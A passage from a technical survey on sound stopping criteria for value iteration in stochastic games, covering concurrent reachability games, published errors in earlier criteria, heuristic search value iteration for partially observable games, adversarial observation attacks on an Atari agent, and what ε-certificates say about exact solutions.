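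This is always safe, because player 2 has an action in each of their states that keeps play inside the component. If player 2 uses only these actions, player 1 must eventually take one of player 1's own exits or never reach the goal. Choosing which smaller components to treat is harder, because the choice depends on the values the solver is trying to find. The method uses the current bounds to pick out sets whose states may share a value, and repeats this as the bounds improve. Kelmendi and colleagues prove that both bounds then converge to the value.

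In the experiments, the extra work was negligible in many cases. In others, a variant that simulates play and updates only the states that matter offset it, sometimes without exploring the whole game. The 2022 journal version corrects a lemma about upper bounds that the update can leave unchanged. The original lemma incorrectly stated that these bounds had to be equal in all states of a component, but the method did not depend on it.

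### Simultaneous moves and the snowball game

When both players move at the same time, the best way to leave an end component may be a mixture of actions, and whether play leaves can depend on both players' choices. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) illustrates this with a game called Hide-Run-or-Slip. Player 1 is hiding and wants to get home dry, and player 2 has one snowball. In each round, player 1 hides or runs while player 2 throws or waits.

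- If player 1 hides and player 2 throws, the snowball is gone and player 1 gets home.
- If player 1 runs and player 2 throws, player 1 gets wet and loses.
- If player 1 runs and player 2 waits, player 1 gets home, slips and gets wet, or stays in the hiding place, each with probability 1/3.
- If player 1 hides and player 2 waits, nothing changes.

If z is the current estimate for the hiding place, the matrix is as follows.

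| | Throw | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 | 1/3 + z/3 |
| Hide | 1 | z |

If player 2 always waits, player 1 has to run at some point to get home. A run that ends the game is equally likely to end at home or in the snow, so player 1 can win at most half the time. The value is 1/2. The lower estimates are 0, 0.25, 0.36 and so on, rising towards 0.5. The upper estimate z starts at 1. In the matrix, hiding is then at least as good as running whatever player 2 does, so the matrix's value is 1 again and U never moves. Any starting z of 1/2 or more also stays where it is.

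To lower the bound, suppose player 2 waits as long as player 1 hides. Player 1 can then leave the state only by running, which is worth at most (1 + U)/3 against a player who waits. The solver can therefore replace U with (1 + U)/3 in each round.

| Iteration | L | U without lowering | U with lowering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.357 | 1 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.413 | 1 | 0.519 |
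| 4 | 0.445 | 1 | 0.506 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the solver stops after four iterations.

For a general end component, Grobelna and colleagues solve each state's matrix using the current upper bounds. They look for player 1's mixes that seem optimal, do better than every mix that is sure to leave the component, and still let player 2 keep play inside. In the snowball game, hiding is one such mix. They then remove the actions those mixes use, keep only the player 2 replies that hold play inside, and compute the value of the smaller matrix. For the snowball game, its single entry is for running against waiting. The best exit is the highest of these values over all the component's states.

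After lowering the upper bounds of all states in the component to the value of its best exit, the method sets aside the state with that exit and repeats the process on the remaining states. In one of Grobelna and colleagues' examples, with three connected states, all three bounds first drop from 1 to 0.9. Two of them then drop to 0.7, and one of those to 0.2. In the next iteration, the state still at 0.9 falls to 0.45 because its bound depended on those of the other two. Grobelna and colleagues prove that the bounds remain valid and that the method stops for every ε above zero, but they had not yet built an efficient implementation.

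Simultaneous moves can also leave player 1 without an optimal strategy. If nobody slips, so that running always gets player 1 home when player 2 waits, the snowball game is the same as Everett's penny game, with running in place of guessing heads and hiding in place of guessing tails. Its value is 1, and player 1 can guarantee a payoff arbitrarily close to 1 but not 1 itself.

Grobelna and colleagues mistakenly state that player 1 has no optimal strategy in the version with slipping either. Suppose player 1 runs with probability 1/4 in every round. If player 2 throws immediately, player 1 wins with probability 3/4. If player 2 waits forever, player 1 wins with probability 1/2. If player 2 waits for a while and then throws, the probability is in between, so player 1 secures the game's value of 1/2. The slip on its own doesn't affect the method, which has to work for games with and without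 optimal strategies.

### Two published criteria that were wrong

Before the 2025 method, two papers had each claimed to give the first stopping criterion for games with simultaneous moves. *Termination Criteria for Solving Concurrent Safety and Reachability Games* (2008) combined estimates that approach the value from one side with a sequence of improving strategies for player 2, whose guarantees were supposed to approach it from the other. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2012) reported a "serious and irreparable error" in the earlier theorem that the improving strategies converge to the value. Improving player 2's mix one state at a time can produce ever better strategies that level off short of the optimum. The 2012 algorithm adds a step that changes the mixes in several states together, chosen by solving a specially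 built turn-based game.

Grobelna and colleagues describe the error as an upper bound that falls too far. In the game that exposed it, one state is worth 0.6, but the 2008 algorithm lowers that state's upper bound to 2 − √2, or about 0.586. This kind of failure is more dangerous for a stopping rule because a solver might report that the gap had closed when the true value lay outside the bounds.

In the second attempt, *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games*, Eisentraut, Křetínský and Rotar (2019) extended the idea of the best exit from turn-based to concurrent games. They recognised the main difficulty, which appears at the start of the snowball game. With U = 1, running with probability 0.01 looks worth 0.99, and running with probability 0.001 looks worth 0.999. The limit of these strategies is to hide forever, which never leaves the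 starting state.

Their definition of leaving, however, used single actions instead of mixtures. In the three-state example, it puts the best exit at 1 for a state whose bound should drop to 0.2, so the bound never comes down. A solver using this criterion would run forever without reaching its tolerance. Křetínský also co-wrote the 2025 paper that identifies the flaw.

### Tight bounds and a worthless strategy

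Correct bounds on the value aren't enough for player 1 to know how to play. Suppose player 1 has two actions, "stay", which returns to the same state, and "go", which reaches the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise loses for good. The value is 0.5. Value iteration raises the lower bound L to 0.5 after one round, and lowering the upper bound U to the best exit gives U = 0.5, so the gap is zero.

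To turn these bounds into a strategy, a program would normally pick the action with the highest estimated value. Going is worth 0.5, and staying also looks worth 0.5 because it leads to a state with that estimate. If the program breaks the tie in favour of staying, player 1 stays forever and earns 0. The bounds certify the value exactly, but the strategy guarantees only 0, so its true gap is 0.5.

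In the snowball game too, either player can get a bad strategy by taking it from the wrong bounds. After four iterations, the bounds are 0.445 and 0.506. The upper bounds give player 1 the strategy of hiding forever, which guarantees nothing. The lower bounds give player 2 a strategy that throws the snowball with probability about 0.05 in each round, so player 1 can win with certainty by hiding until the snowball is gone. The other two strategies are good. With the strategy from the lower bounds, player 1 runs with probability 0.555 and guarantees 0.445. With the strategy from the upper bounds, player 2 always waits and concedes 0.5.

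Player 2 can rely on strategies derived from the upper bounds U. Suppose player 2's mix in every state keeps the average upper bound of the next state no higher than the current state's, whatever player 1 does. The bound then never rises on average during play, and it is 1 at the goal, so the chance of reaching the goal can't exceed the bound in the starting state. An optimal mix has this property in every state where the update does not raise U.

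The matching argument for player 1 fails. A mix from the lower bounds ensures that L doesn't fall on average, but play can circle forever with L at 0.5 and never reach the goal. Chatterjee and colleagues show that the argument works if the strategy is proper, meaning that play is certain to reach the goal or a state with no path to it, whatever player 2 does. "Go" is proper, unlike "stay". They also show how to extract proper strategies from the sequence of estimates. Alternatively, player 1 can store the mixes from every round and use them in reverse order, as if only a limited number of moves remained. This guarantees L, but the memory needed grows with the number of rounds.

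### Fixing a strategy and solving the opponent's problem

The most reliable test is to compute what each strategy guarantees. Once player 1's strategy is fixed, player 2 faces a one-player problem with known probabilities, and the optimal value of that problem is exactly what the strategy guarantees. "Stay" guarantees 0, which leaves a gap of 0.5, so the solver would continue. The gap closes with "go", which guarantees 0.5. Hansen and colleagues note that linear programming solves such one-player problems in polynomial time, even when the original game has simultaneous moves.

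*Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2023) gives a complete method based on this idea for turn-based games. The method replaces the game with a sequence of one-player problems, for which merging end components already gives sound bounds. Any improvement in solving one-player problems therefore also speeds up the method.

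The approach also provides a stopping rule for strategy iteration, which repeatedly fixes player 1's strategy, computes player 2's best response and then improves player 1's choices. Strategy iteration produces bounds from only one side, so it previously had to find an exact optimum before it could guarantee anything. It can now stop at any point with a known error.

Křetínský and colleagues also cover games in which player 1 collects rewards and wants to maximize their total or long-run average. The average is harder because the usual estimates move above and below the value instead of approaching it from one side, so the solver needs new lower and upper bounds. A play that stays in one component forever can also earn rewards in these games, so the solver has to compute the value of staying as well as the value of leaving.

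### How long the wait can be

When players move simultaneously, an algorithm with a sound stopping rule may have to run for an impractically long time. Hansen and colleagues study reachability games with N positions and m actions per player. In the worst case, both value iteration and strategy iteration need a doubly exponential number of rounds, 2^(m^(cN)) for some constant c, before their estimates become useful. If c were 1, a game with two actions per player and seven positions would need 2^128 rounds, about 3 × 10^38, and each extra position would square that number.

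They ran strategy iteration on a game with two actions and seven positions called Dante's Purgatory. Its value is 1.

| Iterations | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.069 |
| 10,000 | 0.134 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.194 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.248 |

The computation stopped there because double-precision arithmetic could no longer represent the strategies. A strategy that wins with probability above 0.9 needs roughly 64 decimal digits. A solver that stopped once its estimate moved by less than 0.00001 would have finished within the first 10,000 iterations and reported an estimate of at most 0.134, because the average change between iterations 1,000 and 10,000 was below 0.000004.

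Progress is slow because player 1 needs very small probabilities. If a game has N positions and the smallest non-zero probability in some near-optimal strategy is 1/l, about N × l^N rounds of value iteration, times a modest factor, are enough to come close to what that strategy achieves. Everett's penny game has one position, so guessing heads with probability 0.01 gives l = 100, and a few hundred rounds are enough. With seven positions, the exponent is 7, and l can also be enormous.

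An upper bound doesn't speed this up. Grobelna and colleagues point out that every state in these hard games is worth 1, so U is correct from the start and only L still has to converge. With the upper bound, though, the solver would report a value between 0.248 and 1 after 100 million iterations and keep running.

Other methods have better worst-case running times. One finds the value by repeatedly testing whether it is at least some number p, using a general procedure for deciding statements about real numbers, and takes at most exponential time. Hansen and colleagues call this method "astronomically more practical" than strategy iteration on their examples, but still not practical in any real sense. A 2021 algorithm by Oliu-Barton runs in time singly exponential in the number of states. Grobelna and colleagues list a practical comparison between it and their own method as future work.

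## How does the rule work when one player cannot see the state?

In the games above, both players could see the state, so a solver could keep a lower and an upper bound for each state. If player 1 cannot see the state, they have to use the same mix in all the states that look alike to them, so a separate bound for each state no longer describes their position.

In a one-sided partially observable stochastic game, only player 1 cannot see the state. Player 1 sees only signals and their own actions, while player 2 sees the state, both players' actions and every signal player 1 receives. Payoffs are discounted by a factor of γ per round. Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček model security problems this way in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2017), because a guard's strategy that works against an intruder who knows everything also works against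 one who knows less. *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2020), by Horák, Bošanský, Kovařík and Kiekintveld, develops the method further and explains how to obtain strategies from its bounds.

### Beliefs

A belief is a probability distribution over the states, given what player 1 has seen. Suppose an intruder is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door, and makes a noise with probability 0.2 on the left and 0.6 on the right. When the guard hears a noise, the probability of the right door rises to 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75. The same noise could lead to a different belief if the intruder used a different strategy, so the guard can compute the belief only by assuming a strategy for the intruder. The intruder can always compute it because the intruder knows both the strategy and what the guard hears.

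Let V(b) be the value of the game when chance draws the starting state from belief b. If player 1's strategy is fixed, player 2 can respond to each starting state separately, so the strategy guarantees an amount α(s) from each state s. From belief b, it guarantees the average of these amounts under b, which is linear in b. Since V(b) is the most that any strategy guarantees, V is the maximum of many linear functions. V is therefore convex, so between two beliefs it never rises above the straight line that joins its values there.

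In a one-shot version of matching pennies, player 2 secretly places a penny heads up or tails up in round one. In round two, player 1 guesses, and earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a correct guess is worth 0.9 at the start. If p is the probability of heads, guessing heads earns p on average and guessing tails earns 1 − p, so the value in round two is the larger of p and 1 − p. Player 2 minimizes this value by choosing p = 1/2, so the game is worth 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45.

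### Storing bounds for every belief

There are infinitely many beliefs, so a solver cannot store a number for each. Heuristic search value iteration, which Smith and Simmons introduced in 2004 for one-player planning problems, stores a finite list for each bound and uses the shape of V to compute the bound at any belief.

The lower bound is a list of linear functions. Each function represents a strategy of player 1 and gives an amount that the strategy guarantees from each state. The lower bound at a belief is the largest of the functions' averages under that belief.

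The upper bound is a list of beliefs, each with a number that V does not exceed there. Because V is convex, the solver can extend the bound to other beliefs by taking the lower convex hull of these points. It also uses the fact that V changes by at most δ = R/2 per unit of distance between beliefs, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the probabilities. R is the range of possible total payoffs.

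To improve the bounds at a belief, the solver builds a one-round game and solves it by linear programming. Player 1 picks a mix of actions, player 2 picks a mix for each state, and the payoff is the immediate payment plus γ times the average bound at the next belief. If the payoff uses the upper bound, the game's value gives a new point for the upper list. If it uses the lower bound, the solution gives a mix for player 1 and a follow-up function for each action and signal, which together make a new function for the lower list.

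### Trials and a tolerance that grows with depth

The solver updates the bounds only at beliefs it meets in simulated play. Each trial begins at the initial belief and repeats these steps.

1. Solve the one-round game twice, once with each bound as the continuation, and update both bounds.
2. Take player 1's mix from the upper-bound game and player 2's mix from the lower-bound game, so that both players are optimistic.
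3. For each action and signal that can follow, compute the next belief and the amount by which its gap exceeds the tolerance for that depth. Multiply this amount by the probability of getting there.
4. Move to the belief with the largest result. If no result is positive, end the trial and update the bounds again at each belief on the way back.

The solver runs trials until the gap at the starting belief is at most ε. In the pennies game, both players are indifferent at first. Suppose the solver begins by trying heads.

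| Trial | Probability of heads at the belief visited | L at the start | U at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The first trial finds the function (1, 0) for guessing heads, which earns 1 if the penny is heads up and 0 if it is tails up. Tails then looks best for player 2, so the second trial goes to the belief that the penny is tails up and finds (0, 1). An even mix of the two functions is (1/2, 1/2), which raises L to 0.45. U stays at 0.9 because both of its points are at beliefs where player 1 is certain of the state and can guess correctly every time. The third trial visits the belief that heads and tails are equally likely and adds a point with value 1/2, which closes the gap between U and L.

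The tolerance grows with depth because an error t rounds ahead is multiplied by γ^t when it is carried back to the start. Apart from a small correction, the tolerance at depth t is ε/γ^t. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, it is 0.11 after one round and 0.29 after ten. If each round's payoff lies between 0 and 1, no gap can exceed 10. The tolerance passes 10 at round 44, so every trial ends by then.

If the gap is at most g at every next belief, updating brings the current gap down to at most γg. Suppose both players use their optimistic mixes from step 2. Player 1's mix is optimal in the upper-bound game, so the payoff there is at least that game's value. Player 2's mix is optimal in the lower-bound game, so the payoff there is at most that game's value. The immediate payments are the same in both games and cancel in the difference between the payoffs, so the two values differ by at most γ times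 the average gap at the next beliefs.

The proof that the number of trials is finite relies on the correction. If the tolerance at one depth is ρ, the tolerance at the next is (ρ − 2δD)/γ, where D is a small distance. When a trial ends at a belief, the gap there is at least 2δD below the tolerance for that depth. Neither bound changes by more than δ per unit of distance, so the gap is also within tolerance at every belief less than D away, and no later trial can end at any of those beliefs at the same depth. Only finitely many beliefs can all be at least D apart from each other, so only finitely many trials can end at each depth. For the tolerance to grow with depth, D must be below (1 − γ)ε/(2δ), which is 0.001 in the example.

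### From the bounds to two strategies

The last section gave undiscounted games in which tight bounds on the value do not certify any strategy. The bounds here do yield strategies, because each is consistent with its own one-step update. *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* calls such bounds "justified".

The lower bound is consistent if, for every function α on the list, player 1 has a mix of actions and follow-up functions such that the immediate payment plus γ times the follow-up averages at least α(s) in every state s, whatever player 2 does. A follow-up may be a mixture of functions on the list, since player 1 can choose among strategies at random. The upper bound is consistent if the one-step update never exceeds the bound at any belief.

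Player 1 starts with the function that gives L at the starting belief and plays that function's mix of actions. After each stage, Player 1 switches to the follow-up function for the action and signal that occurred and plays its mix.

1. Suppose player 1 does this for K rounds and then plays arbitrarily. The claim is that player 1 earns at least α(s) − γ^K × R from every state s.
2. For K = 0 the claim holds, because α(s) is at most the largest possible total and any play earns at least the smallest. These differ by R.
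3. Suppose the claim holds for K rounds. With one more round in front, player 1 earns at least the first payment plus γ times the follow-up, minus γ × γ^K × R. By consistency, this is at least α(s) − γ^(K+1) × R.
4. As K grows, the last term shrinks to zero, so player 1 earns at least α(s) from every state, and at least L on average.

At each belief, player 2 plays the optimal mix from the upper-bound game. The same induction shows that player 2 concedes at most U + γ^K × R after K rounds, and at most U in the limit. *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024) proves this bound in the same way for games in which player 1 perceives its surroundings through a neural network. Since player 1's strategy guarantees at least L, the two strategies form an ε-equilibrium if U − L is at most ε, by the four-line proof given earlier.

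The two players have to keep different records. The next belief depends on player 2's own mixes and on the action player 1 took, so player 2 can compute it even if player 1 plays unexpectedly. Player 1 cannot compute it, because player 2 may have departed from the assumed strategy. In the pennies game, player 1's belief in round two is (1/2, 1/2), so guessing heads looks as good as any other choice. But a player who always guesses heads earns nothing if the penny is always tails up. Player 1 instead carries over the function (1/2, 1/2) from round one, which means averaging 1/2 in each state, and the only way to do that is to guess heads and tails with equal probability.

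Discounting makes the last term in step 4 vanish. It also prevents a lower bound from relying on a payoff that player 1 can postpone forever. If an action only returns to the same state, it cannot justify a lower bound of 0.5 when γ = 0.99, because it delivers only 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. Without discounting, solvers need another method. For example, *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* solves a series of depth-limited versions of the game.

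### Agents whose observations an adversary distorts

Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, apply the method to attacks on what an agent observes. In each round, an adversary sees the true state and reports a state to the agent. The report may be false but must come from a permitted set around the true state. The agent sees only the report and chooses an action, which determines the payment and the next state. The adversary tries to minimize the agent's total payment. Earlier work mostly assumed memoryless players, who react only to the current state or report, but Kaplowitz and colleagues let both players use the whole history.

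In this game the adversary moves before the agent, but the solver is designed for simultaneous moves. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore split each round into two stages. The adversary chooses a report in the first stage while the agent can only pass, and the agent acts in the second while the adversary can only pass. The discount per stage is then √γ, and they divide each payment by √γ to offset the one-stage delay. With γ = 0.81, for example, a payment of 1 in the first round becomes 1/0.9 in the second stage, which is worth 1 after the discount of 0.9. The strategies in the two versions correspond one to one, and corresponding pairs earn the same payoff, so an ε-equilibrium of one version is an ε-equilibrium of the other.

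The split limits which actions the players may choose, which the original method did not allow for. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that the method still terminates and yields an ε-equilibrium under these limits, as long as the agent can always tell which actions are available. Their solver keeps separate lists of functions and points for each set of states that the agent cannot rule out, and never interpolates between beliefs with different permitted actions.

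Their proof requires D to be below (1 − √γ)² × ε divided by the range of payments. With γ = 0.999, ε = 0.01 and a range of 1, this is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. Even with only two possible states, about 800 million beliefs can be that far apart, and the proof rules out only the case where every one of them ends a trial at every depth. Kaplowitz and colleagues call this limit highly conservative, and their runs converged much sooner. Because D affects only which beliefs the trials visit and when they end, a larger D might keep the solver from finishing but would not make its bounds wrong.

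### A toy game with a known value

To test the solver, Kaplowitz and colleagues built a game in which the agent first chooses A or B. (A third option has a penalty of 10, so the agent never picks it.) A leads to state 2 or 3 and B leads to state 1 or 2, with equal probability. The adversary may report state 1 as 1 or 2, state 2 as 2 or 3, and state 3 as 3 or 1. The agent then chooses again, with these payoffs.

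| State | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The game's value is 0. An agent who always chooses B second gets 2 or −2 with equal probability, whatever the adversary reports, and so averages 0. The adversary can keep the agent from averaging more than 0 by always reporting 3 after an opening A and 2 after an opening B. The reports then carry no information, and the agent's best reply is B.

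With a tolerance of 0.01, the midpoint of the solver's bounds was within about 10⁻⁸ of the game's value of 0, although a gap of 0.01 guarantees only that it is within 0.005. The game is also an easy test of the discount because all payments come at the second move, so γ scales them equally and the value stays 0.

For memoryless players, Kaplowitz and colleagues give a value of 0.25. A memoryless adversary cannot report state 2 as 3 after an opening A and as 2 after an opening B, so it cannot fully hide the state in both cases. Their case analysis shows that no memoryless adversary can keep the agent's value below 0.25.

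But 0.25 is only the min-max. The listed memoryless agent opens with A and answers reports 1, 2 and 3 with A, B and C. It gets 0.25 against the listed adversary. If the adversary instead reports state 2 as 3 and state 3 as 1, the agent gets −1 or −2, an average of −1.5. The listed agent and adversary therefore have a gap of 1.75 and are far from an equilibrium.

No memoryless agent can guarantee more than 0. Let m be the smaller of the probabilities with which the agent answers B to report 2 and to report 3. The adversary can report state 1 as 2, state 3 as 3, and state 2 as whichever of the two reports the agent answers with B less often. State 2 occurs half the time, and the agent's average payoff there is 3m − 1. In states 1 and 3, its average payoff is at most −2m. The overall average is therefore at most (3m − 1)/2 − m = (m − 1)/2, which is at most 0 because m is at most 1.

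The memoryless game thus has a max-min of 0 and a min-max of 0.25, and no equilibrium. The minimax theorem doesn't apply because a player who picks one of two memoryless strategies at random has to remember which one they picked.

### Atari Freeway

The largest realistic test was Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Kaplowitz and colleagues limited it to 12 decisions, each lasting 30 frames, and merged states that behave alike. In the standard game, the agent could follow a fixed sequence of moves without looking at the screen, so false observations did no harm. The researchers therefore searched for two starting positions with similar screens and made the two positions equally likely. The adversary could make one screen look like the other by changing each pixel by less than three grey levels on average.

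| Players | Value to the agent |
|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.856748 |
| Agent and adversary both use history | between 0.816584 and 0.816861 |
| Agent and adversary both memoryless | 0.758971 (approximate) |

Kaplowitz and colleagues refer to "exact solving" and to finding "optimal" policies for this game in 2.07 seconds, but their bounds do not prove that either strategy is optimal. The upper and lower bounds differ by 0.000277, so neither player can gain more than that by switching strategies, and the midpoint is within 0.00014 of the game's value. This gap is 36 times smaller than the 0.01 they asked for.

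The bounds also apply to the discounted game. With γ = 0.999, a point earned at the twelfth decision counts as 0.999^11, or 0.989. If no payment is negative, the value without discounting could be as high as 0.8259. That is 0.009 above the upper bound, more than 30 times the gap between the bounds, so discounting could change the value by far more than the solver's error.

If the figure without an adversary is accurate, the adversary reduces the agent's payoff by between 0.0399 and 0.0402. The benefit of memory is less certain. The memoryless figure is 0.058 below the lower bound for players who use history, but it has no bounds. The toy game also shows that a game between memoryless players may have no single value.

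To show that memory helps the agent in Freeway, one would have to fix a memoryless adversary and prove that every memoryless agent earns less than 0.816584 against it, with the same discount, starting positions and distortion limit. Computing an ordinary best response would not prove this, because the best response may use memory, and an agent with memory can earn at least 0.816584 against any adversary. In the toy game, memory lowers the agent's value from 0.25 to 0, so whether memory helps the agent depends on the game.

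On randomly generated games with four actions, the solver took an average of 0.08 seconds for four decisions, 1.48 for six and 52 for eight. A game with ten decisions and 3.1 million states took 2,200 seconds and used 8.6 gigabytes of memory. The solver was much faster on Freeway because merging left only 5,242 information sets, compared with 87,375 for the random games with eight decisions.

### No policy is best from every starting state

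The gap in these runs applies only to one starting belief. In ordinary one-player problems, a single policy can be optimal wherever the game starts, but some games in this model have no such policy. The 2020 paper that introduced the model showed this for memoryless policies and left open whether a policy with memory could always be optimal from every start. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that some games have no such policy even when memory is allowed.

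The example has three states and two actions. With γ = 0.99, an agent who always plays the first action earns 0 from state 1 and the maximum of 100 from states 2 and 3. An agent who mixes the two actions equally earns 50 from every state. A policy that is best from every state would therefore have to earn 100 from state 3 and at least 50 from state 1.

Suppose such a policy exists. If play starts in state 1 and the adversary reports truthfully, the agent must at some point try the second action, since the first one earns nothing there. Say this first happens after n reports of state 1. An adversary who starts in state 3 can also make n reports of state 1. The agent then sees the same history, so it tries the second action with the same probability. In state 3 that action earns nothing and leads out of that state, so the agent earns less than 100, which contradicts the assumption.

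For the same reason, the lower bound needs a list of functions. The two policies above give (0, 100, 100) and (50, 50, 50). If state 1 has probability p, the first guarantees 100(1 − p) and the second guarantees 50, so the first is better when p is below 1/2 and the second when p is above 1/2. A solver that closes the gap at one belief may still have a wide gap at another.

### When both players have private information

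In poker, each player knows something that the other does not, so neither can compute the belief that player 2 tracks in a one-sided game. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to such games with a fixed number of rounds. These games are equivalent to game trees, so linear programming and counterfactual regret minimisation also apply to them.

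Instead of a belief, the solver uses an occupancy state, which is a probability distribution over pairs of private histories, one for each player. A private history lists a player's own actions and signals. The strategies that both players have used so far determine the occupancy state. Neither player can observe it during play, but a solver that chooses strategies for both can compute it, along with the next occupancy state and the expected payment.

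When the conditional probabilities of player 2's histories given player 1's are fixed, and only the probabilities of player 1's histories vary, player 1's best-response payoff against any future strategy of player 2 is linear in the probabilities that vary. Player 2 chooses the strategy that minimizes this payoff, so each of player 2's strategies gives a linear upper bound on the value. Player 1's strategies give lower bounds in the same way. Delage and colleagues use continuity properties to extend the bounds to occupancy states with different conditional probabilities.

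Their solver has to store these strategies with the bounds, because solving the later part of the game again can give a strategy that fails in the whole game. They show this with matching pennies, where the players move in turn without seeing each other's choice. If the first player chooses heads or tails with equal probability, every reply gives the second player the same expected payoff, so a fixed reply is optimal in the rest of the game. But if the first player deviates, the fixed reply can lose every time. Both players have this problem here, while in one-sided games only the uninformed player does. When the gap between the two bounds at the start of the game is at most ε, the solver returns the strategies stored with them.

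Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025), in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, describe this tracking as ad hoc bookkeeping and argue that it is necessary because the solver plans as if a central authority knew the occupancy state. They instead give each player an occupancy set, which contains every occupancy state consistent with that player's own strategy so far, whatever the opponent has done. In the pennies game, the guesser's set in round two contains every possible mix of heads and tails. A strategy's final score is its worst payoff over the set, which is the payoff it guarantees. Always guessing heads scores 0, and guessing heads or tails with equal probability scores 1/2 before discounting, so the guesser no longer treats them as equally good.

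Escudie and colleagues prove that this conversion preserves both the payoffs and the equilibria of the original game. They contrast it with a 2023 method by Sokota and colleagues, which assumes that both players announce their strategies publicly. That method converges to a unique solution of its converted game, but the resulting strategies can be highly exploitable in the original. A gap measured in a converted game therefore certifies an approximate equilibrium of the original only if the conversion preserves the payoff each strategy guarantees. Escudie and colleagues' solver, which is built on occupancy sets, matched or outperformed existing methods on standard test games.

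## What does an ε-certificate show about the exact solution?

A correct certificate proves that neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. Solving the game exactly may mean finding its exact value, an exact optimal strategy, or a complete description of optimal play, and these can take very different amounts of work.

Allis's grades of solution, which Bowling and colleagues adapted for poker, follow roughly the same division. A game is ultra-weakly solved when its value is known, weakly solved when strategies that achieve that value from the opening are also known, and strongly solved when strategies are known that achieve the value of every legal position. An ε-certificate by itself reaches none of these grades, because it gives only an interval that contains the value and strategies that fall short of the value by at most ε.

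The strong grade suits games like chess, where both players see everything. Bowling and colleagues point out that it is not well defined when information is hidden, because a position after the opening has no single value. For example, if player 2 hides a penny and player 1 earns 1 for guessing which side is up, player 1's position is worth 0.5 when heads and tails are equally likely and 0.9 when heads has probability 0.9. In such games, a complete description of optimal play must be the set of all optimal strategies. A certificate gives at most one member of that set for each player, even when its gap is zero.

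### Good strategies that are nothing like the optimal one

Suppose player 1's payoff matrix has rows (0, 1) and (−δ, 1), where δ is a small positive number. Row 1 guarantees player 1 at least 0, and column 1 limits player 1 to at most 0, so the value is 0. Row 1 is player 1's only optimal strategy, because putting any probability on row 2 gives a negative expected payoff against column 1. But if player 1 plays row 2 and player 2 plays column 1, then L = −δ and U = 0, so the gap is δ. With δ = 0.001, a solver with a tolerance of 0.001 could stop there and return a strategy that has no action in common with the optimal one.

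We can measure a strategy's distance from optimal as the probability that has to move to reach the nearest optimal strategy. If player 1 plays row 2 with probability r, the distance is r and the exploitability is rδ. The distance therefore equals the exploitability divided by δ, and is at most the gap divided by δ.

Every matrix game has a constant K such that the distance from any strategy to the nearest optimal one is at most K times the gap. This follows from a theorem that Hoffman proved in 1952, which limits the distance from a point to the solutions of a system of linear inequalities to a constant times the amount by which the point violates them (*Complexity of Error Bounds for Systems of Linear Inequalities*, 2025). Player 1's optimal strategies are the mixes that earn at least v against every column. These conditions are linear inequalities, and a strategy's largest violation of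 them is its exploitability.

In the running example, with rows (3, −1) and (−2, 2), K is 1/3. Moving player 1's probability on row 1 away from 1/2 lowers the guarantee by 3 per unit in one direction and 5 in the other. Moving player 2's probability on column 1 away from 3/8 raises the most player 2 can lose by 4 per unit in either direction. So if the gap is 0.01, both probabilities are within 0.0034 of their optimal values.

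We seldom know K when solving a game. We can't compute it from the number of actions alone, because δ can be as small as we like even in a two-by-two game. (At δ = 0 the rows are identical and every mix of them is optimal.) *Radial-type error bounds for semidefinite feasibility problems without strict feasibility* (2026) notes that explicit formulas for the smallest constant in Hoffman's theorem exist but are typically very hard to evaluate. *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) derives a constant for non-degenerate payoff matrices. The derivation separates the actions that the equilibrium uses from those it does not, which we can do only once we have more or less solved the game.

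The constant is still useful in proofs. According to *Towards A Deeper Geometric, Analytic and Algorithmic Understanding of Margins* (2014), one algorithm for approximate equilibria shrinks its error by a constant factor per round, and the proof relies on a Hoffman-type bound.

The certificate gives some information about the optimal strategies even without K. If some row earns Δ less than the best row against player 2's strategy y, any optimal strategy for player 1 plays that row with probability at most (U − L)/Δ. This is because an optimal strategy earns at least v ≥ L against y, while a strategy that plays the weak row with probability p earns at most U − pΔ. With a gap U − L of 0.01 and Δ = 0.5, the limit is 2%. In the δ example, the gap and Δ are both δ, so the limit is 100% and rules out nothing.

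Outside matrix games, the distance can shrink more slowly than the gap. If player 1 picks a number x between −1 and 1 and receives −x² whatever player 2 does, the solution is x = 0. Playing x = 0.01 then has a gap of 0.0001, and the distance is the square root of the gap. Something similar happens in quantum zero-sum games, where players choose quantum states instead of probabilities. *Breaking 1/ε Barrier in Quantum Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves a distance bound linear in the gap when some equilibrium has full rank, the quantum counterpart of a mix that uses every action. Otherwise, it proves only a bound based on a power of the gap.

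### Approaching the optimal strategies without settling on one

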